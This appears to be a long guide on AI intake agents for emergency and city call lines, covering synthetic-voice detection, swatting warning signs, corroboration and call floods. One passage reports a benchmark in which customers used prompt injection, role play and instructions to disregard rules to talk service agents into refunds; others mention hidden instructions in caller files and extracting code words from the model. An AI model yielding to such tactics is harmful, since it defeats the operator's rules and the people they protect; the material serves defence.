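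The result depends heavily on how common synthetic hoaxes are, and nobody has a reliable count. If a campaign produced 50 synthetic hoaxes in 10,000 calls, the detector in the illustration would be right about one flag in five. An operator could reasonably take flags more seriously during such a campaign.

### Honest callers with synthetic voices

Even a perfect detector would flag some honest callers. People who have lost their speech may type their words and have a device speak them, sometimes in a clone of their old voice. Translation apps speak for people who don't know the local language, and AI assistants make calls for their users. Some watches call for help after a hard fall and play a synthetic message.

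If 50 of the 10,000 calls came from honest people using synthetic voices, a perfect detector would raise 52 flags, 50 of them on those callers. An agent that hung up on every flagged caller would mostly be refusing people who are disabled, hurt or unable to speak the local language. It should instead ask whether a device or app is speaking for someone. If an AI assistant is calling, the agent should also ask whom it is calling for and whether that person can come to the phone.

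The boundary between real and synthetic speech is also becoming less clear. Some newer compression methods use a neural network to rebuild speech from a short code. For 28 of 31 such methods, ARCAS flagged nearly every rebuilt recording of a real person. Those recordings count as fakes in the test, but if telephone services adopt these methods, ordinary callers' speech will be rebuilt in the same way.

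### What a flag can justify

A flag is evidence that a voice is synthetic, but the operator's decision depends on whether the report is true. In the earlier example, one in ten reports of violence is true. Suppose that a fifth of the false reports use a synthetic voice, and that the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of human voices. It would then flag about 21% of false reports and about 2.5% of true ones, including a few from callers who use speech aids.

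With these invented rates, a flag divides the odds that the report is true by about eight, lowering the chance from 10% to 1.3%. Under the costs assumed before, that chance is still just high enough to justify sending officers with a warning. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of frightened callers, a flag would lower the chance only to about 6%. The absence of a flag would raise it only to 12%, because most hoaxers in this example use their own voices. An unflagged call therefore needs the same checks as before.

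A flag can justify an extra question, a note in the record and an earlier start to outside checks. It also justifies saving the original audio, which may help staff link several calls in the same artificial voice. Contact Center Pipeline advises call-takers who suspect a deepfake to alert a supervisor, who should then inform everyone involved. The record should state that software flagged the voice as possibly synthetic, not that the call is fake, because officers tend to see what the dispatcher has led them to expect. Like a failed number check, a flag cannot justify refusing or delaying help.

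When a request can wait, staff can test the voice by asking the caller to perform short tasks that live voice conversion handles badly. In *PITCH* (2024), such tasks made fakes easier for both people and software to detect. They might suit a request for someone's records, but they would be unsuitable for a call about a shooting, and some disabled callers could not do them.

### The Philippine filter

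The Philippine Department of the Interior and Local Government (DILG) claims the country's emergency line already filters AI-generated calls. In DILG's *Unified 911 Now Blocks AI and Robo Prank Calls*, Francis Fajardo, who heads the line's national office, says the system can check whether a call is AI-generated. The department does not explain how, and gives no test results or false-alarm rate.

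The department does report that prank and abandoned calls fell by 98.3% after a modernised system started in September 2025. That figure combines pranks with calls in which the caller gave up, and it covers the whole new system, so it is not evidence that voice detection works. The department also mentions patterns linked to automated dialling, so the filter may rely mostly on how calls arrive. That is easier to judge than a voice, because a machine that dials hundreds of times leaves an obvious trace in the call log.

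The system also automatically gives lower priority to calls from numbers with a pattern of prank reports. Unless it can recognise spoofing, someone could make repeated prank calls using a victim's number and push her next real call down the queue. Other countries should find out how many honest callers the filter has stopped before they copy this system.

### Callers who believe a fake

No synthetic-voice detector at the emergency centre could have exposed the false kidnapping in Lawrence, Kansas, in 2025, because the woman who called 911 spoke in her own voice. The voice that sounded like her mother's had been on a different call, which the centre never heard. The woman was sincere, so testing her honesty would only have made her story seem more believable.

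Police then looked for other evidence by tracking the mother's phone to her workplace. When it began to move, they carried out a high-risk stop of an innocent driver's car. They took the movement as a sign of an abduction because they already expected one. Phones leave workplaces every day, so the movement alone made an abduction barely more likely.

The agent should ask such a caller how she knows what she is reporting. If she only heard it over the telephone, the agent should record that, and officers should know it before they stop anyone. The question also works for a caller who is lying, but it is most useful here because a sincere caller will usually answer it truthfully.

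The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* collects press reports from the United States and Britain about a prank in October 2025. Pranksters used AI to make a picture of a homeless man inside their home and sent it to parents or housemates, some of whom believed it and called the police. In Poole, on the south coast of England, the prank led to an emergency response.

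Here the caller can at least forward the picture. Some image generators add an invisible marker that software can detect, and finding one would be strong evidence that the picture is synthetic. A picture without a marker could still be synthetic, because other generators don't add one, and even a real photograph may show a different house or an earlier year. The file may also contain hidden instructions, like the altered recordings described earlier, so the model that controls the agent's tools should not open it.

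A parent at work who receives such a picture can report it honestly without knowing whether there is an intruder. The sender knows, and may be easy to reach. Someone should call the sender while officers are on their way, but an unanswered call should not cancel the response, since a teenager hiding from a real intruder might send a photograph and then keep quiet.

### Why a voice is no longer a password

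Some organisations have accepted a voice as proof of identity, either because software matched it to a stored recording or because staff recognised it as a colleague's. Cheap voice cloning makes both methods unsafe. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners usually mistook a clone for the real person, and an attacker can get the recording needed to make one from a voicemail greeting.

A detector doesn't solve this. If it missed 5% of clones and attempts were independent, an attacker who made a fresh clone for each attempt would have about an even chance of getting one past it within 14 attempts. Honest people would also fail the voice check when they were ill, frightened or on a bad line.

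An intake agent should therefore give a familiar voice no weight when it decides who may see, change or withdraw a report. Dispatch staff need the same rule for a caller who sounds like their supervisor and wants to change an order. The code words and return calls described earlier don't depend on how the caller sounds.

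## Questioning the caller and finding corroboration

A caller's words are almost as poor a guide to honesty as the caller's voice. Many honest callers also show the official warning signs of a hoax, and neither people nor software can reliably recognise a lie from its wording. The agent should therefore use the call to collect checkable facts, and the operator's software should start checking them while the caller is still talking. The most useful checks provide corroboration, meaning evidence for the report from a source the caller does not control.

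### Warning signs and screening questions

The FBI's August 2026 notice lists signs of swatting for schools, businesses and the general public. CISA's *Managing Swatting in Your Center*, a one-page 2024 guide for emergency centres, lists similar signs and suggests that call-takers ask for the caller's full name and location, and ask why the caller did not dial 911 and why there is no background noise. Neither document estimates how often genuine callers show each sign, so most of the entries below are judgements.

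| Sign | Honest callers who show it | How a prepared caller avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet, blocked or all-zero number | People who use calling apps or are hiding from someone | Spoofs an ordinary number |
| Non-emergency line | Everyone who reaches an agent on that line | With difficulty, if he is in another state |
| Call from abroad | Travellers and relatives overseas | Uses a US internet number |
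| No other reports | Many people reporting something inside a home | Makes a second call |
| Vague or changing details | Many frightened or confused people | Has a language model keep the story straight |
| No name, number or location | People who are hiding, lost or in shock | Prepares the answers |
| Mispronounced local names | Visitors and people with another first language | Looks them up |
| Calm or scripted manner | Probably most callers | Acts frightened |
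| No good reason for not dialling 911 | People who misjudged the danger or found this number first | Prepares an excuse |
| Silence in the background | People who are hiding, or whose phones filter out noise | Plays a recording |

A prepared caller can avoid nearly all of these signs, so their absence is very weak evidence that a report is true, and their presence is only slightly stronger evidence that it is false.

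The agent should not ask CISA's question about background noise, which is the worst of the four. The Public Safety Threat Alliance warns that swatters already play recorded gunfire and screams. Asking about silence tells a hoaxer what to add next time, and it would make a woman hiding in a cupboard explain why she is being quiet.

CISA also advises call-takers to repeat questions because liars may contradict themselves, but genuine callers do too. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a review of research on cardiac arrest calls, cites a study in which the patient's relatives could adequately describe what had happened in only 54% of cases. In *All sorts of colours of emotions*, ambulance call-handlers said they sometimes struggled to get even an address from a distressed caller. The facts may also change between answers, for example if a gunman walks into another room. If the agent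 repeats a question, it should be about something that stays the same during the call, such as the caller's relationship to the person who lives there.

### Calm callers

The FBI's list includes a calm manner that does not fit the incident. In *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* (Tuffley, Folke and colleagues, 2023), trained listeners rated callers' emotional stress in 655 genuine cardiac arrest calls from the Copenhagen area. In 444 calls (67.8%), the caller did not seem stressed. Many of those callers were healthcare professionals, but even among relatives of the patient, 180 out of 361 did not seem stressed.

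Without the professionals, the share was 59%. If nine in ten hoaxers also sounded calm, a calm voice would cut the odds that a report is true by about a third, which is too little to change most decisions. People may react differently to a shooting than to a collapse, but it isn't safe to assume that callers reporting a shooting will scream.

Bean, Wulff and colleagues (2026), in *From Caller to Suspect*, played real or simulated 911 calls about violent crime to members of the public, and simulated ones to police officers. Both groups were more suspicious of callers who seemed less emotional or less urgent. The officers were also more suspicious of men than of women who read the same script. Bean and colleagues describe the case of Thomas Perez, whose call led a dispatcher to feel that "something was off". Perez later falsely confessed to murdering his father, who turned up alive days afterwards.

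*Deception Cues During High-Risk Situations*, by contrast, found that deceptive callers in real homicide calls tended to come across as more emotional, nervous and overwhelmed. ProPublica investigated a trainer who teaches police to identify killers from callers' tone, pauses and use of words such as "hi" and "please". Researchers have tried and failed to confirm his claims, yet some prosecutors have used the method in court. This evidence concerns callers who concealed their own part in a crime, so it may not describe swatters, but it is still a strong reason to keep any emotion score out of the agent's decisions.

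### How well people and software detect lies

People detect lies barely better than chance. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special help. On average, they were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Because they called 39% of the truths lies, a verdict of "lie" multiplied the odds that a statement was a lie by only 1.2. In *The (Mis)utilization of Cues During Deception Detection in 911 Homicide Calls* (2025), 93 people who judged samples from 110 real emergency calls also could not detect deception accurately.

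Vocal cues are weak evidence of lying. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites a meta-analysis of 41 studies that covered nine cues, including pauses, speech errors and speed. Only higher pitch and slower responses were reliably linked with lying. Pitch had the larger effect, at 0.27 standard deviations. If half of all callers lied, judging them by pitch alone would give the right answer about 55% of the time. On the telephone, a caller may also respond slowly because the connection lags or because she is translating in her head.

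Software that analyses text detects lies better, but still far from well enough. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from its training data. Large language models did slightly worse than older statistical methods. The most common task was spotting fake reviews, which has little in common with judging whether a caller's report of a gun is true.

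Lies are also much rarer on a public line. Suppose 20 of 10,000 callers lie, and a detector correctly classifies 74.4% of liars and 74.4% of honest callers. It would flag about 15 liars and 2,555 honest people, so only about one flag in 170 would be correct. Loconte and colleagues found a similar weakness in the research. When 90% of statements belonged to one class, the average model was right 83.6% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 90%.

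Asking the agent's own language model whether a caller is lying works no better. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, models judged between 67% and 99% of messages to be true, and GPT-4 suspected deception only when asked to look for it. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) concluded that more capable models alone would not solve the problem. These studies tested models that are now old, and Loconte and colleagues stopped searching for studies in March 2025. Newer models may do better, but they would have to work with the same weak cues.

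A liar can also use a language model. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell true stories from invented ones. They then had human volunteers and Llama 3.3, a freely available model, try to fool it by rewriting stories it had classified correctly and with confidence. The volunteers made 52.7% of the invented stories pass as true, and Llama 3.3 made 90.6% pass. Both had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's score after each one, whereas a caller would not see the score.

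The researchers then asked Llama to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning lies, and 35.4% of the invented ones passed as true after a single rewrite. Some of that change may have come about because the researchers chose stories with extreme scores. But the result suggests that an intake agent can make a false report look more honest just by summarising it. Staff who want to judge a story should use the recording or the exact transcript.

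Liars also tend to give fewer details that can be checked. Detecting lies by that pattern is only about 60% accurate, according to Loconte and colleagues. Checking the details is much more useful.

### Sources that the caller does not control

Each source of corroboration has a drawback, and an attacker may be able to fake it or use it against the person who needs help.

| Source | What it costs | What an attacker could do |
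|---|---|---|
| Other calls about the incident | Nothing extra, but an incident indoors may produce none | Call again with another number and voice |
| A contact at a school or business | Staff time to keep numbers current, including for nights and holidays | Ring the centre and pose as the contact |
| Cameras and sensors | Money, and surveillance of people who have done nothing | Send old or synthetic video |
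| Earlier incidents at the address | Old suspicions that follow a household | Make several hoaxes so that staff doubt a later real call |
| A registry of likely targets | A sensitive list of threatened people's homes | Register a victim's home to weaken the response to her calls |
| A code word | Confusion when people forget it or never knew it | Learn it by living with the person who chose it |

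The number of calls to expect depends on the place. A shooting in a crowded school can bring many calls, but a threat in a private house may bring only one. The agent should ask each new caller what is happening before it mentions any earlier report. Real witnesses usually differ on small points, so two accounts that use the same phrases are more suspicious than two that differ slightly. A second call is much stronger evidence if a mobile carrier locates the phone near the scene.

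Some later calls only repeat the first. If a hoaxer phones a school with a threat, the secretary will honestly report it to the police, and parents may call after reading about it online. The software should group these calls with the original threat because none of the callers has seen a gunman.

The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends that centres set up contacts in advance with school administrators and corporate security managers. The call-taker must dial the stored number, since anyone can call and claim to be the head teacher. A test call each term would show whether the number still works.

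**Cameras and sensors.** A school's own cameras are useful because a distant caller does not control them. The school can limit the loss of privacy by giving the centre access only during an incident and logging each use. Video from the caller's phone is easier to get but easier to fake. *Live video from bystanders’ smartphones to medical dispatchers in real emergencies* covers 838 emergencies in which callers sent video. Dispatchers reported no difficulty working with the caller in 89.3% of the 604 cases they rated, though 12.5% of the callers who answered a survey found it moderately or extremely difficult to connect. Those callers wanted medical help and had no reason to deceive anyone. The agent should never treat a refusal to send video as suspicious, because a lit screen could reveal where someone is hiding. Street microphones that listen for gunfire would not reliably detect a shot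 fired indoors, so the lack of an alert should not count against a caller either.

**Address warnings and registries.** Guidance for election workers on the FBI's complaint centre website suggests adding a note to the dispatch system that tells responders to ring a stored number before they arrive. Fox News describes a voluntary registry of such addresses in Arizona. An entry should trigger a telephone call but never lower the priority of a report by itself. Otherwise a violent man could register the family home as a likely target of false reports, and the police would doubt his wife when she called. Staff should therefore meet each adult in the household alone to confirm that they want the entry, and should give it an expiry date. Only the dispatch software should be able to read the list.

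Sharing reports between centres would help with bulk hoaxes. According to the Public Safety Threat Alliance, a swatter can currently use one number in five counties without any of the centres noticing. Of the 766 people it surveyed, 445 wanted a national database. Even with one, a matching number would only be a reason to check the report.

**Code words.** CISA suggests that a centre agree on a code word with each likely target, store it in the dispatch system and change it routinely. The word works best when the call-taker rings the resident and the resident says it. A caller who doesn't know the word may be a guest, a child or a resident too frightened to remember it, so not giving it proves very little. A second word could mean "I am in danger and cannot speak freely". The language model should never receive either word, because a caller might persuade it to reveal them. The call-taker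 can compare the answer with the record instead.

### What the agent asks and what the software checks

The agent should first ask for the facts responders need, and leave questions that mainly test the caller's story until help is on its way.

1. **"Where is the emergency?"** The software checks that the address exists and begins its searches.
2. **"What is happening right now?"** If the caller reports a threat to life, the agent brings in a call-taker at once. The remaining questions appear on the call-taker's screen, and the agent fills in the answers as it hears them.
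3. **"Where are you now, and is it safe to talk?"** If it isn't safe, every later question should need only a yes, a no or a tap on the phone.
4. **"Did you see or hear this yourself, or did someone tell you?"** An honest caller who has believed a fake will often reveal it here.
5. **"What can you see or hear at the moment?"** Old photographs and property listings can't supply the answer. If the caller mentions a red van outside, the first officer can look for it before going near the door.
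6. **"Who else is there, and who else might have noticed?"** This may lead to a witness. A telephone number from the caller is not independent evidence, as Barriss showed in Wichita.
7. **"What is your name, and how can we reach you if we lose the call?"** The caller may decline.
8. **One fixed fact again, in different words.** The record keeps both answers, with their times.

The software can use the address from the first question to look for other calls nearby, earlier incidents, a registry entry, a stored contact and recent hoaxes with the same details. It also runs the location check described earlier. The results should go only to the call-taker, not to the model that speaks to the caller.

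Every caller who reports the same kind of incident should get the same questions, in the same order and the same tone. If the agent asked for extra detail only when it doubted someone, a hoaxer could call repeatedly and learn which answers raised doubt. If a caller names a classroom that doesn't exist, the agent should thank him and continue, and the software should alert the call-taker. A wrong address does need correcting, because responders may go to the wrong house, so the agent can ask for the full address and the nearest junction without suggesting either.

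APCO's *What Public Safety Telecommunicators (PSTs) Need to Know About Swatting* tells call-takers to notify a supervisor about a suspected hoax. The supervisor can call the contacts while the call-taker stays on the line with the caller. Neither should accuse the caller, because an honest person might hang up and a hoaxer would learn that the story had failed.

### How to pass doubt to responders

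The dispatcher should give officers facts instead of a score or a verdict. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted an AI system less the more certain it was that someone had lied. An officer who heard "87% likely to be false" might dismiss the warning, or trust it so much that he walked up to a real gunman. The number would also look far more precise than the evidence behind it.

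A useful message would be: "One caller reports a man with a gun inside 14 Elm Street. Nobody has confirmed it. The caller says he is in the house, but we have no location for his phone. We are ringing the owner now." This tells officers what to prepare for and what is still unconfirmed. "Probable swatting" would not tell them what to prepare for, and dispatch information can prime officers to miss a threat as well as to expect one. In Taylor's simulator, officers who expected a phone seemed to react much later to a gun.

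When new evidence arrives, the dispatcher should say what has changed and how the centre knows. "The owner has answered the number we hold and given her code word" is much better than "update: appears false".

### Three signs that count almost as one

Several of the FBI's signs of swatting have the same cause. A distant swatter calling over the internet often has to use a non-emergency police line, which doesn't automatically show the caller's location. A dispatcher who treats the internet number, the non-emergency line and the missing location as three separate warnings is therefore counting much of the same evidence three times.

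The invented figures below cover every line at a centre. They describe 1,000 real reports of violence and 1,000 hoaxes.

| Sign | Real reports | Hoaxes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency line | 100 | 600 | 1/6 |
| No location | 150 | 750 | 1/5 |
| Internet number | 200 | 800 | 1/4 |
| All three together | 60 | 480 | 1/8 |

The correct ratio for the combination is 1/8, but multiplying the three separate ratios gives 1/120, which makes the evidence of a hoax look 15 times stronger than it is.

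Under the original costs from the earlier section, sending officers with a warning is best when the chance that a report is true is between about 1% and 29%. Suppose one report in five is true. The correct ratio lowers the chance from 20% to 3%, so officers should still go with a warning. The wrong ratio lowers it to 0.2%, so nobody would go.

An agent that answers only the non-emergency line needs a further correction. Every call there has the first two signs, so they cannot distinguish one caller from another. In this example, only 4% of violent reports on that line are true. An internet number multiplies the odds that a report is true by only 3/4, because 60% of the real callers on the line have one too. The probability is then 3% again. An operator should estimate the ratio for the whole combination of signs from its own closed cases, or count only the strongest sign until it has enough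 cases.

### A hoax and a genuine call about the same house

Two people call the non-emergency line a month apart about a house whose owner streams video games. She joined the centre's registry after someone swatted her. Both callers use internet numbers, and the centre has no location for either. Assume again that one such report in five is true. All the percentages are illustrative.

| Evidence | Share of real reports | Share of hoaxes | Ratio | First call: chance it is true | Second call: chance it is true |
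|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | | | 20% | 20% |
| Internet number, non-emergency line and no location | 6% | 48% | 1/8 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| A fixed fact changes | 30% | 50% | 3/5 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| No other call in three minutes | 60% | 90% | 2/3 | 1.2% | |
| Owner answers and gives her code word | 1% | 50% | 1/50 | 0.025% | |
| Nobody answers the owner's number | 80% | 40% | 2 | | 3.6% |
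| Neighbour reports a bang, and the carrier places her phone next door | 30% | 1% | 30 | | 53% |

In a hoax call, a man says calmly that he has shot the owner of a house and is still inside. The agent brings in a call-taker within seconds, and officers set off, warned that the report is unconfirmed. The man correctly names the owner and describes the hall, but both are visible in her videos. The software therefore gives these details a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they are not evidence either way, and it gives his calm voice the same ratio. He first says he is the owner's brother, then later her cousin. The call-taker thanks him and continues the call.

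After three minutes without another call, the chance that the report is true has fallen to 1.2%, still just enough to keep the officers moving. Then the supervisor reaches the owner on her stored number, who gives the ordinary code word, not the one for danger. The chance falls to 0.025%, and the dispatcher cancels the response before any officers reach the street. The supervisor tells the owner what has happened and arranges for an officer to visit later. The call-taker doesn't tell the man that the officers turned back or why.

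If the owner had not answered, the chance would have risen to 2.4%. The officers would have continued with the warning, stopped out of sight and watched the house while the supervisor kept trying to reach her.

**The genuine call.** A lodger says quietly that the owner's former partner is downstairs with a gun. Her phone has no credit, so she is using an app to call the non-emergency number, which she found on the police website. She sounds as calm as the hoaxer did. She says her room is at the back of the house, then says it is at the front. So far her call seems no more credible than his, and it gets the same response. Officers are already on their way, with a warning that the report is unconfirmed.

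Nobody answers the owner's number, but this only doubles the odds that the report is true, because people often miss calls. In the second minute, a neighbour dials 911 and reports shouting and a bang before the call-taker has mentioned the house. The carrier's data locates her phone next door. A hoaxer could have arranged a second call, but not easily one from that location, so the chance that the report is true rises to 53%.

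If the software had multiplied the three related signs, it would have put the chance at about 0.25% before the neighbour called, and no officer would have left. Even after her call, its estimate would have been only 7%, too low for a full response.

With the correct figure, the dispatcher sends a full armed response and an ambulance. The dispatcher tells the officers what the neighbour reported, and that only the first caller has reported seeing a gun so far. The dispatcher also tells them that the lodger is upstairs, which room she may be in, and that she says she is unarmed, so that they don't mistake her for the gunman.

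## Handling exaggeration, decoys, floods and repeated attempts

Some abuse can't be detected from a single call. If one caller reporting a burglary falsely says the intruder is still there, a few other people wait slightly longer. If half the city learns to do this, the agent can no longer tell which burglaries are still in progress. Silent calls can also block a line if a thousand arrive in an hour, though one means little. An operator has to look for these patterns across all its calls, and many honest callers will fit them too.

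### Callers who exaggerate to be seen sooner

Medical services have sorted people by urgency for much longer than intake agents have, and some patients have learned to influence the result. *Choreographing Triage*, a study of three British general practices, found patients using phrases such as "severe mental illness" or "complex patient" in online forms to get urgent appointments. Doctors learned to discount such language. One doctor took a graphic description of vomiting blood as a test of whether the doctor would call back. A patient who really is vomiting blood may therefore suffer because other patients exaggerate.

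Some people who exaggerate are right that a triage system has underrated them. For *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* (2025), Pather, Mash and van Hoving interviewed 20 doctors in South Africa. One described patients who lay in a wheelchair, apparently unable to talk, until a nurse had assessed them, and then got up and sat in an ordinary chair. At another hospital, patients in the lowest triage category often waited more than 16 hours. A doctor there recalled a young patient in that category who had abdominal cramps, gave up waiting and died the same day.

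Neither study measured how common exaggeration is. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing found that people who live or work near open drug markets sometimes exaggerate incidents when they call emergency lines, out of fear and frustration. It suggests that police first meet these callers, explain the costs of exaggerated calls and offer other ways to deal with the underlying problem.

### What happens when callers learn the rule

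Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which people change their answers or behaviour once they know how a rule will sort them. Suppose 100 people report a break-in, and the agent gives priority to anyone who says the intruder is still inside. At first, only the ten callers who really have an intruder say so. Once word spreads, 30 of the other 90 falsely say the same. The priority queue now holds 40 calls, and the 60 people who truthfully said the house was empty wait behind 30 who lied. Only a quarter of the callers in the priority queue have an intruder, compared with a tenth of all callers.

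*Strategic Classification* (2015) treats this as a game. The designer chooses a rule, and people then alter what it measures if the reward exceeds the cost. The designer wants a rule that is still accurate after these changes. The paper gives efficient methods for some kinds of cost, but shows that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people who cannot see the rule still try to improve their chances, as the British patients did.

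*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured how much worse a model's predictions become when people know how it works, using 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how they used their phones and offered up to 1,000 shillings if its model classed them as, for example, high earners. When the researchers revealed how the model worked, a standard model's predictions became 23% worse on average. The predictions of a model that allowed for how easily people could change each behaviour became only about 8% worse. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. An intake agent could similarly rely less on what the caller says about an intruder and more on what a neighbour reports.

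The agent should ask about things that an officer or a city record will soon confirm. When someone reports a burglary, "Which window is broken?" is a better question than "How urgent is this?" because anyone can claim that a burglary is urgent, but an officer will see whether that window is broken.

A city can discourage inflated claims by checking a random share of them and paying nothing on any it finds inflated. Suppose a resident has an honest claim of $400 for a damaged wheel and could inflate it to $600. If the city checks a share q of claims and every check finds the truth, inflating the claim pays more on average when 600(1 − q) > 400, so the city would have to check a third of all claims to remove the temptation. If it also charged a $400 fine, checking one in five would be enough. The selection has to be random, because if the city checked only claims above $500, people would ask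 for $499.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people's behaviour departs substantially from the rational model, so the city should adjust the share after seeing how claims change.

Fines work much better for payments than for emergencies. A caller who misjudged a noise looks the same in the records as one who lied about it, and fear of a fine could stop both from calling. Staff can instead compare a random sample of priority calls with what officers found. If officers used to confirm 60% of reported intruders and now confirm 20%, the question no longer works well and the operator should change it.

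**Rules that are safe to publish.** An operator can tell the public that a person will take the call if someone is in danger, because a liar who uses this rule only gets to speak to a call-taker sooner. Publishing a rule may also reduce complaints. Doctors in one rural South African district told Pather and colleagues that advertising how triage worked had helped quite a lot. Code words, stored contacts and registered addresses must stay secret, because a caller who knew them could defeat the checks that use them.

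### Talking an agent into a concession

A caller who wants money can also try to change how the agent applies the rule. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models as customer-service agents in ten settings, including an airline, a bank and a healthcare portal. The benchmark has 100 scripts in which a customer uses direct prompt injection to try to get something the rules don't allow, such as a refund. Two language models graded each reply from 0 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

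| Technique | What the customer does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divides a request into harmless-looking parts for the agent to combine | 26% |
| Pressure | Adds demands or conditions meant to override the rules | 19% |
| Role play | Asks the agent to act as someone with fewer restrictions | 12% |
| Disguise | Hides the request in code or unusual formatting | 12% |
| Instruction manipulation | Tells the agent to disregard its rules | 10% |

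The airline agent gave in about 56% of the time and the hotel agent 28%, while the healthcare, housing and second-hand sales agents gave in between 2% and 6% of the time. Among the models, DeepSeek v3.2 gave in most often, at 26.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 22.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 14%, GPT-4o at 8.5% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 6.5%. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so a buyer can't assume that a newer model is harder to persuade.

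These rates may not carry over to a city claims line. With about ten scripts per setting, the airline's result may reflect a few unusually good scripts. Newer models that resist injection much better have also since replaced the ones tested. Zhang gave the agent no tools, so a "success" might be a promise of a refund that no software would have paid. Zhang also examined only the agent's first reply, whereas a real caller can keep arguing.

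The success of splitting suggests checking the finished tool call. A filter that reads each sentence separately may find nothing wrong, but the call still contains the full refund amount. Ordinary software should compare that amount with the rules before a person approves it. The agent should also never promise a payment, because the resident would reasonably expect to get it.

### Decoy calls

A decoy call draws officers away from something the caller wants to hide. In 1994, police in San Diego noticed many 911 hang-up calls from pay phones on one block near the Mexican border, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Officers sometimes spent more than an hour on a call and found nothing. One officer watched the phones, talked to drivers and shop owners, and learned that unlicensed taxi drivers were calling to keep police away from their pickup spots, and that drug dealers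 were making decoy calls too.

People on their way home from a night out also made prank calls, and travellers misdialled the code for an international call. Blocking calls from all 20 phones would have stopped the decoys, but it would also have kept people nearby from reporting real emergencies. Instead, the owners removed ten phones and moved several others, and the officer put up warning signs and painted the 9 keys red. Calls to 911 from the phones fell by half, and responses to other calls became faster.

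Mobile and internet phones have made a phone's location less useful, but the location of the supposed incident still matters. Software can review reports that officers found to be false and check what happened elsewhere in the district while the officers were responding. If three false reports of fights in the north coincided with three warehouse burglaries in the south, the dispatcher should keep a car in the south the next time a fight is reported in the north, and still send someone to the fight in case it is real.

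### Floods of calls

A telephony denial of service attack floods a phone system with calls so that other people cannot get through. The FBI's *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks Can Disrupt Emergency Call Center Operations* says attackers try to keep each call going as long as possible. They may recruit people on social networks to call by hand, or use software that makes hundreds of calls at once. Some attackers demand money to end the flood. MS-ISAC, an information-sharing group for state and local governments, adds in *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks* that criminals have used floods to stop victims from hearing about an unauthorised bank transfer. Floods can also be accidental, as when a scam text message mistakenly tells people to call 911.

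An early notice, APCO's *Telephony Denial of Services (TDOS) to Public Safety Communications Phone Service*, reported more than 200 attacks on public-sector telephone systems. CISA's *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks* (2022) describes one centre that suffered 12 or more a day during 2020 and 2021, all on its non-emergency lines. The attacker connected several call-takers to the same call and played ringing, recordings or unclear voices, which kept them on the line asking questions. Sometimes six call-takers were tied up this way, and they realised what was happening when they recognised each other's voices.

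If an attacker connected two copies of an agent, the copies might not notice and could keep asking each other for an address until a time limit ended the call. The software should therefore check whether the agent's own questions appear in the caller's transcript.

Robocalls began flooding the emergency centre in Round Rock, Texas, at about 1 p.m. on 4 August 2024, and normal service returned at about 8 p.m., according to KVUE's *Central Texas 911 call lines were 'intentionally' overloaded on Sunday*. Nearby police departments had trouble hearing callers, lost location data and found that other jurisdictions were answering their calls. Talk1370's *Sunday's regional 911 issues caused by telephony denial of service attack* reported that the flood affected at least 21 agencies.

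Automation has made such attacks easier. In *9-1-1 at Risk*, DeMar (2026), who works for a company that sells 911 technology, notes that an abuser on the old wired network could make only one call at a time. Robocalls removed that limit, but a call-taker can quickly recognise a recording. A voice agent, by contrast, can answer questions and keep the call-taker talking.

In November 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, published a warning about Retell AI, whose software lets customers build voice agents. In that warning, *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency*, Kriplani (2025) wrote that the software's weak restrictions let people with little technical knowledge make large numbers of convincing fake calls. The warning is about scams and misinformation and doesn't report an attack on an emergency centre, but an attacker could presumably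 direct such calls at one. It advises developers to require human approval for high-volume tasks. A police force can't impose that on the companies whose software its attackers use, so it has to prepare for the calls.

A flood of fake calls can overwhelm a centre's call-takers even when the agent has capacity to spare. Suppose ten fake calls arrive each minute and each lasts six minutes. The agent then has 60 fake calls in progress, far fewer than the 240 that Seoul's system can take at once. But if half of the fake callers report a threat to life, and a call-taker needs two minutes to deal with each, they will keep ten call-takers busy, which may be more than a small centre has on duty.

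### Which honest callers each defence blocks

| Defence | Honest callers who may not get through |
|---|---|
| Limit the length of the queue | Anyone who calls after it fills, however serious the emergency |
| Block a number that calls too often | People whose calls keep dropping, people who share an office or hospital number, and the owner of a spoofed number |
| Ask callers to speak or press a key | People who are hiding, injured, deaf or unable to understand the question |
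| Close an online route | People who cannot safely or easily use the telephone |
| Send extra calls to another centre | People in that centre's area, if the flood follows |

**Queue limits** treat honest and fake callers alike, and a machine that redials instantly is more likely than a person to get the next free place. *Access to general practice appointments and sustainable change* found that some British practices switched off online forms outside office hours, partly for patients' safety and partly to limit requests. An operator that does this needs to keep another route open. One that relies on an online form also needs an alternative, because some people can't use the form. In *Unintended consequences of online consultations* (Turner, Morris and colleagues, 2021), a patient said there was "no way" her 92-year-old mother could reach a doctor online.

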